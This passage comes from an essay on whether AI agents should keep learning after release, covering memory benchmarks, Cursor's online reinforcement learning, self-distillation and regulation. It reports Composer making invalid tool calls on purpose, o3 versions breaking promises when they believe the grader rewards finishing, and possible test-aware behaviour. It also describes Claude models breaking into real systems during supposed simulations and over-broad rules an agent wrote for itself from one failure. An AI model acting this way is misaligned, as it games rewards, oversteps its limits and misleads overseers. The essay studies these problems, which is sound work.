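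Overall progress did not slow down, though Ord had expected it to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and credited reasoning models. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, likewise thinks that long chains of reasoning learned through reinforcement learning have probably sped up progress. Some of this is compatible with Ord's view that such training helps mainly by making longer thinking useful. If he is right, customers pay for part of the improvement each time they use a model, and a developer cannot spread that cost across them by training once.

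Anthropic has since published its own loss curve, which also falls over time. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. To show whether ten times as much practice on invoices is worth the money, a laboratory would have to publish the pass rate on unfamiliar office tasks at each level of training, with the amount of thinking per task held constant.

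## What learning on the job can do so far

Simulated practice is useful only if it improves work that the training did not contain. By the same standard, an agent that has worked at a company for a month should handle next month's invoices better than an identical agent that started today. Few tests make this comparison directly. Most of the available evidence concerns notes and skills that agents save in files, because this is much easier to set up than retraining them at work.

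### Five assignments in one job

*Continual Learning Exam*, which appeared in October 2026, has 120 tasks written by more than 50 professionals and covering 89 roles. Each task consists of five assignments, or levels, in the same job. In one task, the agent maintains an old processor design. It works out which later bug fixes affect the company's chips, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the design's security and writes up the known faults for customers. Later levels reuse findings from earlier ones. An agent must pass each level to reach the next, and to pass it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

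The weights stay frozen, but the harness keeps its notes and skills from one ladder to the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission per level. In a second run, agents that failed a level were told which part of the checklist they had failed and could revise their work once. The best score rose to 47.7%, and the median gain across 17 systems was 5.3 points.

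It is hard to tell how much of this is learning. Levels that an agent never reaches count as failures, so an agent can lose five levels because of one early mistake. The table shows the best system's second run.

| Level | Passed, as a share of all ladders | Passed, as a share of ladders that got this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.8% | 86% |
| 2 | 56.7% | 66% |
| 3 | 39.2% | 69% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 85% |
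| 5 | 23.3% | 70% |

The last column doesn't fall steadily, even though the checklists get longer. Experience may be helping, or the agent may reach the later levels mainly in jobs it was already good at. If an agent learned nothing and passed each level it reached with probability *p*, its expected score would be

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

With *p* = 0.76, this is about 47%, almost the same as the best real score.

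The gain from feedback is also ambiguous, because the agent revises the same work it has just failed, and a second try could help even an agent that forgets everything afterwards. The paper proposes wiping the agent's notes before each ladder and keeping everything else the same, which would settle the question, but it does not run this comparison.

The harness affects the results. In the second run, the same six models passed an average of 28.2% of levels with Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with another harness, OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent may keep better notes, or it may just be better at running tools.

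### Games with unfamiliar rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did include an agent without memory in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with rules that a model could not know from pretraining. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard does not. An agent plays each game five or ten times, gets a score after each round and has to discover the rules for itself. The gain in the table is its average score in the last few rounds minus its average score in the first few.

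| What the agent keeps between rounds | Kimi K3, average score | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, average score | Claude Opus 5, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.9 | +0.3 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Complete record of earlier rounds | 48.0 | +16.9 | 48.2 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons it writes after each round | 40.4 | +14.8 | 48.8 | +11.6 |
| Workflows taken from successful rounds | 37.0 | +4.8 | 37.8 | +0.7 |
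| Records it can consult when it chooses, in the harness OpenCode | 50.2 | +17.1 | 53.8 | +21.3 |

This is good evidence that current agents can learn from experience without changes to their weights. Agents with a complete record improved a lot, while those without memory didn't improve. Claude Opus 5 did even better in Claude Code, where it gained 27.1 points.

The agents also compare fairly well with people. Li and colleagues recruited 21 to 30 college students for each game. The best student in each game reached a peak score of 84.3 on average, compared with 80.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in OpenCode. But this compares the best of more than 20 people with the model's average over three attempts. The top five students in each game averaged 75.1, below the model's 80.1.

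Summaries can do harm when they rest on too little evidence. In a game about making gems, one agent tried a combination of ingredients that failed, then wrote itself a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. An accounts agent could make the same mistake if procurement objected to one consultant's invoice and the agent then made a rule never to post consultants' invoices. A complete record at least lets the agent check what happened, though it takes longer to reread.

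Half the games change their characters or layout between rounds but keep the same rules, which is closer to office work. Li and colleagues compared the changing version of these games with a fixed one. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per round in the fixed version but by only 2.2 in the changing one. Claude Opus 5's improvement dropped much less, from 4.1 points per round to 3.5. Weaker agents sometimes remembered which menu position had worked but not why, and chose that position again after the menu changed.

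Even these games are easier to learn from than a job. The score arrives as soon as a round ends and the next round starts immediately, while feedback on an invoice may take weeks.

### Lessons that help in one role and hurt in another

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues, 2026) tests how widely agents can reuse written skills. Its benchmark, AFTER, has 382 workplace tasks in six roles at technology companies, such as project manager and data scientist. It also includes 22 skills, which are files of instructions for things like working with PDFs or writing database queries. After an AI model revised the skills once, the share of tasks that agents fully completed rose by 3.7 to 6.7 percentage points, depending on the size of the agent's model.

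Such a lesson may help only in the role where it was learned, as with the skill for PDFs. Revising the skill on project managers' tasks raised the score on those tasks by 11.7 points, and revising it on data scientists' tasks raised theirs by 6.2. But using either version in the other role lowered the score by 4.8 to 7.5 points. Project managers mostly want a summary for executives, whereas data scientists want the numbers from the file.

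Belikova and colleagues also gave five systems for revising skills either narrow or more varied experience. After narrow experience, two of the systems improved by about 14 and 15 points on the tasks they had learned from, but their scores on new tasks changed by +2.5 and −2.7 points. After more varied experience, the five systems improved on new tasks by about 5 points on average, with changes ranging from −3.9 to +18.0. Models trained in a single simulated environment have much the same weakness, and an agent working at one company gets narrow experience almost by definition.

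Agents also did better when their skills were written from several models' records, scoring 73.1% on test tasks, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% when the skills were based on one model's records. Records from weaker models were more useful than those from stronger ones, perhaps because they contain more mistakes to learn from.

Notes can even make an agent worse at the job where it wrote them. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) describes Trainee-Bench, a test in which an agent spends two days as an intern. The second day has the same kinds of task as the first, such as auditing transactions, but with different details. After the first day, the agent is told which checkpoints it missed and writes notes on what it learned. The average score then fell from 0.42 to 0.36 for GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1.

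Both models improved slightly on hard tasks and got worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues think the agents had few failures to learn from on easy tasks, and that a lesson about one checkpoint distracted them when the next failure came elsewhere. No comparison group repeated the second day without notes, so some of the drop may come from the new details. The models are also old. GLM-5 succeeded on 45% of the main set of tasks and GPT-4o on 13%, but Fu and colleagues did not run the two-day test on GLM-5.

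In a separate experiment on hard tasks, hints from a person raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83. Some improvement was inevitable because the hints gave away much of the strategy. Still, such a large increase suggests that the model could use a good lesson but had trouble working one out itself. A bookkeeper who explains the $25,000 rule supplies such a lesson.

### Why weights are harder to change

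An agent can't keep everything it has experienced in its current session. Patel illustrates this with Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each. As it reads, its working memory grows by 320 kilobytes per token. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold only

$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9} \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token}$$

That is a difference of about 35 million times.

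The ratio compares storage, not useful knowledge. Working memory holds a large set of numbers for every token, however unimportant, while training keeps mainly what helps to predict many different texts. Still, the comparison helps explain why a model can apply the $25,000 rule after reading it once, and why remembering long texts this way takes so much storage. A million tokens would take about 320 gigabytes in Llama's working memory, more than twice the 140 gigabytes its weights occupy. Designers have found ways to compress this memory, and saving short notes instead avoids most of the problem.

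If a lesson were trained into the weights, the model would no longer need it in its context. But each example changes the weights only slightly, and a workplace provides few examples. A small company might receive a dozen invoices over $25,000 in a year, whereas Surge trained its model on 16,000 rollouts in the simulated computer shop. The developer could train the model on the same dozen invoices many times, but it might then memorise them without learning the rule.

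Catastrophic forgetting can also damage the model's other skills. A developer can limit this by leaving the shared weights unchanged and training a small set of extra weights for each customer. This also keeps one customer's rules separate from another's, but it doesn't supply more examples.

### Learning from hundreds of millions of requests

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has plenty of examples, because the more than 400 million daily requests to its Tab model all teach the same skill. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains Tab on programmers' responses to the edits it suggests. In their simplified version, the model earns 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the programmer rejects it and gets nothing for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion is worth on average

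$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%.

This kind of training needs programmers' reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show how good the new one's choices are. Cursor therefore releases an update, collects reactions to it and trains again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

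By Cursor's own figures, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so much of the improvement came from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. The model did learn on the job, but it took a huge number of users to teach it this one narrow judgement.

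Cursor later extended the method to Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the main advantage is learning from real users, who are much harder to simulate than their computers. Each cycle collects billions of tokens of real interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and checks that the new version hasn't become worse. Cursor can release an update every five hours. Compared with the earlier version, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

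These gains are small, but the model had already practised extensively in simulation. Learning from real users didn't prevent reward hacking. At first, Cursor left attempts with invalid tool calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

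Composer can now learn many different things from its users, but what it learns still applies to all of them. Jackson and colleagues say that a single round of feedback is too noisy to learn from without large batches, and that they are only exploring versions for particular organisations. Other companies are also investing in the field. *Noeri raises $110M to help companies build living AI systems that self-improve* (Wheatley, 2026) reports on one startup, and *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Microsoft has updated its own offering for improving agents continuously. This investment suggests demand, but it doesn't show that a model can learn one company's habits in its weights.

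### Self-distillation

A method called *on-policy self-distillation* might get more out of each example. It relies on the fact that a model can learn from a session immediately, even though it forgets afterwards. Training then tries to make the model behave without the session as it would have behaved with it. For the $25,000 rule, this could work as follows:

1. The agent works at the company for a week, and someone from procurement explains the rule. The explanation is now part of the session.
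2. A copy of the model that hasn't seen the session receives another $45,000 invoice and makes its own attempt. This copy is the *student*.
3. The same model with the session in view reads the student's attempt. At each token, it calculates how likely it would have been to choose every possible next token. This copy is the *teacher*.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
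5. The process repeats with other invoices, including some below the threshold, so that the student doesn't learn to send everything to procurement.

In one common form, training reduces the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here *x* is the invoice, *c* is the session that only the teacher sees, and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written before token *t*. As before, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. When deciding what to do with the invoice, the student might give posting it a probability of 90% and sending it to procurement 5%, while the teacher gives the reverse. At most other tokens the two nearly agree, so training should change little there.

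The method is "on-policy" because the student learns from its own attempts. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), distillation normally needs a stronger model as the teacher, but here the teacher only has more information than the student. Patel points out two advantages over ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needs no grader to score the result, and it corrects the student at every token instead of giving one score for the whole attempt. It also avoids a fault of simple imitation, which would train the model to reproduce the whole week's transcript even when only one sentence in it mattered.

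Early results are encouraging, especially on forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher an expert's demonstration. Their models learned new tasks better than models that imitated the demonstrations directly, and forgot much less. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method balanced learning to solve programming problems with keeping other abilities better than GRPO did.

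The method can also use ordinary conversations, which resemble a working day more than tidy demonstrations and programming problems do. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the teacher is given the user's next message, which often shows what was wrong with the previous answer. Training on real conversations this way made models better at following instructions without making them worse at other things.

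Cursor already uses a version of self-distillation in a product. In a long attempt with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake. The model with the reminder then acts as the teacher for that step only. Cursor does this before release, so self-distillation can improve practice in advance as well as learning on the job.

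Deciding what a user's comment should change is still difficult. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that one message can imply several changes, each for different circumstances, or give no reliable basis for any. Suppose the bookkeeper writes, "This should have gone to procurement." She may mean this invoice, this supplier, all consultants or everything above a threshold. If the teacher guesses wrong, self-distillation will put the wrong rule into the weights, where nobody can read or delete it as they could with a note.

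The teacher's assessment of each token also becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, such as posting the invoice, because the rest of the attempt follows from that error. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the error onwards.

### Letting a model build its own practice

Self-distillation still depends on what the agent happened to see. Patel has a more speculative idea, dreaming, in which an agent would have more to learn from because it would train in its own simulation of its work. Coding agents already have a command that compresses a long session into a summary. Patel imagines a similar command that uses a large amount of computation for practice instead.

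Patel cites EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games, as a precedent. After two hours with an unfamiliar game, it would probably beat a person with the same practice time, but it played dozens of imaginary steps for every real one. Patel admits that simulating the world is much harder than simulating a game.

The closest attempts so far are in robotics. In *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026), an agent looks at recorded tasks, such as handling objects with a robot arm, and builds simulated exercises for the same abilities. It also writes the program that tests whether an attempt succeeded, but people review that program before practice begins. *DREAM* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds a robot's new workspace as a simulation and generates demonstrations there, so people don't have to record them all by hand.

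Dreaming, in which an agent rehearses earlier tasks in its own learned simulation, might also reduce forgetting. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes an agent that learned four small grid games one after another while rehearsing the earlier ones this way. It could still play all four at the end of each of its three runs, whereas an agent that only replayed stored experience could not do so in any of its three. These games are much simpler than a job such as accounting.

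The proposal's main weakness is that an agent can build into its simulation only what it knows or guesses. If it has never heard of the $25,000 rule, its simulated procurement department won't enforce it. Dreaming would make more sense for a skill that takes repetition even after someone has explained it, such as working quickly in a company's peculiar old ledger software. The company could let the agent practise on a copy of that software, with a person checking the graders.

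### Turning failures into the next model's training

Developers can also learn from deployment in a less speculative way, by collecting the mistakes that agents make at work and building environments around them for the next model. DeepSeek does this with records that its employees and partner companies choose to share. *Reinforcement Learning Without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) explains how this approach can work even when no program can check the original task. Brown leads applied research at Prime Intellect, which offers tools for this kind of training.

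The records show what users ask for, but not whether the agent did it well. Other models can read a finished session and look for the point where it went wrong, which is easier when they can also see what happened later. The developer turns these judgements into rubric questions. To make a task that the next model can definitely solve, the developer starts from a known ending and removes the steps that led to it. For example, the developer could take a settled invoice dispute, keep the order, receipt and early emails, remove the correction, and ask the model to find it. With a simulated ledger, the developer can plant the same kind of mistake in many invented companies.

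Robinson (2026) writes in *Recursive Model Improvement* that Cursor starts looking for failures by using users' ratings and comments, tests of which version people prefer, and complaints from its own engineers. Cursor uses these to choose harder tests and training tasks. One kind of test gives the model the logs, Slack discussions and documents from a real software failure and checks whether it can reach the engineers' diagnosis. Robinson suggests replacing a test once models score about 90%.

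Cursor still needs simulated tasks even though its models also learn from users. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Cursor learns from real use which skills the model lacks, then uses simulated tasks to let it practise them thousands of times.

Brown thinks reinforcement learning is suited to improving a skill rather than adding a lot of new knowledge. If so, failures at many companies could teach the next model to check whether a written procedure is out of date, but not what each company's current rule is. Much of the process also still needs people. General Agent, Prime Intellect's system for generating tasks, builds a fixed set before training, and its developers leave updating them during training to future work.

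### A company that learns faster than its models

A commenter on Dwarkesh Patel's December 2025 essay took this process further and proposed judging the whole company instead of the individual model. Tens of thousands of copies of the model would work for customers and report what they couldn't do. Other copies would decide which missing skills mattered most, build environments for them and train the next version. Each skill might take 1,000 times as much experience as a person needs, but the company could still acquire it sooner because so many copies would be gathering experience at once.

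The arithmetic is simple. If a person needs time *H* to learn a skill, the models need *R* times as much experience, *N* copies collect it in parallel, and building the environments and retraining take time *D*, then the company needs

$$T = \frac{RH}{N} + D$$

Suppose a person learns the skill in six months, *R* is 1,000 and there are 10,000 copies. The copies collect enough experience in about 18 days. If the rest takes three months, every copy of the new model has the skill in under four months.

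This is a good answer to the claim that slow-learning models can't keep up with a changing economy, but it assumes that the copies have different experiences, are allowed to share them and can recognise their own failures. The argument also doesn't extend to local knowledge. By the same formula, if only five copies work at the one company where a skill is useful, collecting the experience would take 100 years.

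The commenter conceded that this wouldn't work for a one-off event such as winning a war. A company could still practise parts of the job, such as planning supplies, since armies do that regularly.

Most rare events at work are less extreme. A company may combine two accounting systems only once, after a merger, but thousands of other companies have done the same. A model could learn from their mistakes if those companies shared their records, but it would still have to find out on the job which of the two merged companies' finance directors has the final say.

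## Keeping all learning before release as a safety measure

An agent that learns on the job can learn bad habits there. Suppose a bookkeeping agent asks procurement about doubtful invoices, the clerks dislike the delay, and the developer trains the agent on their reactions. The agent may learn to stop asking. If its weights stay fixed after release, nobody can train that habit into it. This is a reason to finish all training before release, even where learning on the job would be cheaper.

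The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) makes the clearest case for fixed weights in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Developers currently train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it, so testers examine the same model that customers later use. For example, if a model makes no dangerous mistakes in 3,000 independent tests, a tester can be 95% confident that it makes one in less than about 0.1% of similar situations. That result still holds six months later if the weights are fixed and the work resembles the tests, but if the weights change daily, it applies only to the first day's model.

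Fixed versions also make faults easier to trace and undo. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the developer can run the same weights on the same invoice, find the cause and move customers back to an earlier version. This works only for models that the developer hosts, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. The drawback of identical copies is that they all share any fault, though finding it at one company also reveals that the others have it.

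Fixed weights also protect a model from users who would teach it badly. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a developer that pools lessons from many users could stop some of them from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. A dishonest supplier might teach agents at a few companies to approve any invoice that contains a certain phrase. A user can still mislead a fixed model within a session, but can't change the weights that other customers use.

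None of these writers wants to ban all learning after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* comes closest. It expresses the hope that companies won't release agents with "unbounded" updates to the public, meaning updates that can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. Its main concern is updates that nobody can read. Patel starts from similar facts but concludes that the safety methods and the rules will have to change.

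### Whether safety training survives more learning

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later learning could overwrite a refusal just as it can overwrite a skill because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, no barrier separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". The Initiative describes a programming assistant whose users occasionally object when it refuses. Many have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from their satisfaction gradually refuses less, even if no one attacks it.

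That example is hypothetical, but experiments show that training can have unexpected side effects. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) cites a 2025 study in which models trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour became misaligned in much broader situations. In a less serious case, rewarding a "Nerdy" personality made a model mention goblins more often.

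Both models were trained deliberately and were not learning from their own work. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it plausible that gradual learning would have similar effects. However, self-distillation has let models learn new tasks with little forgetting. Those experiments mainly measured skills, though, and a model could keep its skills while becoming less willing to refuse.

A developer also has less control over what a model learns on the job. Before release, the developer can remove an environment that rewards dishonesty, but after release it can't choose its customers' incentives. The essay on continual learning and alignment compares a model in this position to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. One advantage of learning after release, according to the same essay, is that a developer who sees an agent misbehave in an unfamiliar situation could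 correct it quickly.

### Rules that assume a finished product

Laboratories publish a *system card* with each major model, describing its abilities, risks and safety test results. Government institutes also test models before release. If a model keeps learning after release, the system card and test results gradually stop matching the model people use, and there is no natural point at which it becomes a new version.

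The law relies on similar assumptions. Wilf-Townsend (2025) notes in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some of their rules only to models whose training used more than a certain amount of computation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. But a copy of a model that learns at a pharmaceutical company for a year may gain abilities that its original training computation and tests don't reflect.

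The AI Act partly accounts for change. Providers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date. If a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, continues to learn, its provider can specify certain changes in advance and make them later without a new assessment. That works if the provider can predict what the system will learn, which is hard for an agent that might do almost any office job.

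Responsibility is also less clear when a model keeps learning after release. Wilf-Townsend imagines that a laboratory trains a model not to discriminate by race, a software company adapts it for insurance, and an insurance agent unintentionally makes it discriminate through everyday use. The agent caused the change but is the least able of the three to detect or prevent it. If the weights are fixed, the laboratory usually has both the expertise and the control, so it is the obvious party to regulate.

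Patel proposes inspecting AI companies monthly or quarterly instead of checking each model before release. The inspections would also cover models that a company uses internally. He notes that Anthropic had used its Mythos model internally since February 2026 but did not release it to the public until June. Inspectors would still have to decide which copies to examine if each customer's copy had learned something different. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could threaten privacy.

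### Fixed weights, changing behaviour

Agents' behavior already changes at work without any change to their weights. Suppose the bookkeeping agent writes itself a note that procurement dislikes delays and that it should post consultants' invoices directly. The next morning, the agent behaves differently, although its weights are exactly those the developer tested. If several agents share their notes, the bad rule spreads to the others.

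Long sessions can have a similar effect. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite studies in which models became less accurate as their context grew, and others in which a series of messages gradually made them less likely to refuse. They count these changes as a form of continual learning, along with notes and changes to weights, and argue that testing a model only at release misses all three.

Notes are still easier to control than weights, because the employer can read and delete them. But an agent may accumulate months of notes that refer to one another, and a tester can't easily invent a realistic set before release. To get the full benefit of fixed weights, a laboratory would also have to ban or strictly limit notes, and someone would then have to tell the agent about the $25,000 rule again every morning.

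### Reward seeking that grows during training

Practice before release can itself teach bad traits, such as *reward seeking*, a tendency to pursue whatever the model thinks the grader rewards. This is hard to detect. In a simulated bookkeeping job, for example, a reward seeker and an honest model both match invoices correctly when the grader rewards correct matching.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that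 they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend across 14 programming tests involving trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model more often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the model had not simply become more responsive to documents.

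The size of the trend varied between tests. Both sets of documents also made the early version break its promise less often than before, probably because they drew attention to honesty. More importantly, these were not released models, and safety training might have reduced the effect.

Adding environments may not help. Højmark and colleagues recall a well-known experiment in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right and ignored the coin. A developer can correct this by putting the coin in other places, because running right then no longer earns the reward. No such correction exists for a model that accurately works out what each grader rewards, because that strategy gets full marks in every environment.

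Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-workers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical account of why traits spread in training. It predicts that more varied training, with computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The basic idea resembles the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to small language models. In a simple form,

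$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here *z* measures how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and *w* is the factor by which one training step multiplies that attempt's probability. The average level of the trait rises if attempts that show it tend to become more probable, even if the grader doesn't score the trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* illustrates this with a toy model in which reward depends only on an action's quality. Traits that correlated with high quality became more common, and traits that correlated with poor quality became less common. A trait that appeared in no attempt could not become more or less common.

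An invented example shows why variety matters. Suppose a developer runs 64,000 rollouts, split evenly across its training environments. With ten environments, training can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them up to 6,400 times. With 1,000 environments, the limit is 64. In both cases, all 64,000 rollouts can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with another toy model, in which reward seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough.

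The same arithmetic applies to good habits that work everywhere, like checking whether a procedure is out of date, which is why laboratories hope that variety will produce transfer. So the theory doesn't imply that varied practice must produce a reward seeker. That depends on how often the model tries each strategy at first and how much reward each one gets. Reward seeking scores higher than honest work when the grader has loopholes, but even a perfect grader scores them equally.

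The evidence is also mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the experiment and did not find the effect. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the effect may appear only with more training or in a more capable model. Nobody has yet shown how the effect changes with the number of simulated workplaces.

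Learning on the job doesn't avoid reward seeking, because users' reactions also act as a grader. Cursor's Composer learned to avoid penalties for risky edits by asking questions. Training in advance at least leaves time to look for reward seeking before customers use the model, but a reward-seeking model may pass safety tests by working out what they reward. OpenAI reports that, by the end of capabilities training, it was sometimes hard to tell whether a model thought it was in a safety test. Testing fixed weights is less informative if the model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested.

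### Four incidents in supposed simulations

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to find a secret on a fictional target's computer and told they had no internet access. The partner that built the tests had misconfigured them, so the models did have access. The four models involved included an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and an internal research model.

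The models reacted differently to signs that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The internal model tested whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it eventually realised its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated.

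When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said it was dealing with real systems after only 1% of its actions. Stronger evidence made the model admit more often that the internet might be real, but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned the original route only when a message explicitly said the system was on the public internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, along with recklessness in pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to hide its actions and no goal beyond the exercise.

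Anthropic's investigation doesn't show that practising in simulations teaches models to treat the whole world as a simulation. Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in records of reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced it, so some kinds of simulated practice may be part of the remedy.

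The incidents weaken the claim that testing fixed weights is enough. Anthropic's earlier audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because the company had never tested an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Behaviour also changed within a session. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise just before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the step.

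On the other hand, fixed weights made the investigation much easier. Anthropic could restart the same model from a point in the record, change one piece of evidence and see what it did. If the model had been learning throughout, Anthropic would have needed a copy saved at that point. Anthropic could also compare versions in a simulated reconstruction, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

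### Putting every skill in every copy

If a developer trains a skill in advance, everyone who uses the model gets it. This is harmless for invoice matching, but a model that has practised finding weaknesses in payment systems could help a thief as well as an auditor. If an agent learned that skill at a security firm instead, and what it learned stayed there, far fewer people could misuse it. The more occupations a developer simulates in training, the more such skills the shared model will contain.

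Training in advance lets the laboratory decide what to leave out. It can decline to build an environment, test for dangerous abilities, or put filters around a model it hosts. An agent that keeps learning could pick up the missing knowledge later. The essay on continual learning and alignment points out that a malicious user could feed it harmful material one piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole set of training data. Keeping dangerous skills in a few copies is safer than having them in every copy, but only if someone controls who can teach those skills and which copies receive them.

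### Delayed, tested and confined updates

A developer can allow some learning after release without letting each agent change freely.

| Arrangement | What the developer can test | How to undo a bad lesson | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect lessons and release a new version every few months | Each version, thoroughly | Return to the previous version | Lessons arrive late |
| Update often, with a short test each time | Mainly known problems | Return to the previous version | Unfamiliar problems can get through |
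| Keep notes at one customer | The model with sample notes | Delete the note | The agent may write or follow a bad note |
| Keep separate weights for one customer | A sample of customers' copies | Restore that customer's earlier weights | Many versions to test, and a high running cost |

Delaying updates keeps most of the advantages of a fixed model. According to the essay on continual learning and alignment, laboratories may keep freely learning agents mostly internal and release tested snapshots of them. Testing takes time, but the delay matters little for skills that change slowly. If 40% of tasks changed each year, as in the earlier example of staleness, another month of testing would leave only about another 3% of tasks out of date.

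More frequent updates leave less time for testing. Cursor can update Composer every five hours, or about 1,750 times a year. If a full safety assessment took two weeks, the developer could complete only 26 a year by running them one at a time. It could run a short test on every update and a full assessment every two weeks, but a fault might then reach customers up to two weeks before the full assessment began. The essay also suggests a small amount of daily character training, which reinforces a model's intended values, before each new version goes out.

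A regulator could also set a *drift bound*, a limit on how far a model may move from the version that testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests this along with logs of what the model has learned. The difficulty is choosing what to measure. An obvious choice is the average difference between the two versions' probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{now}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{tested}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon$$

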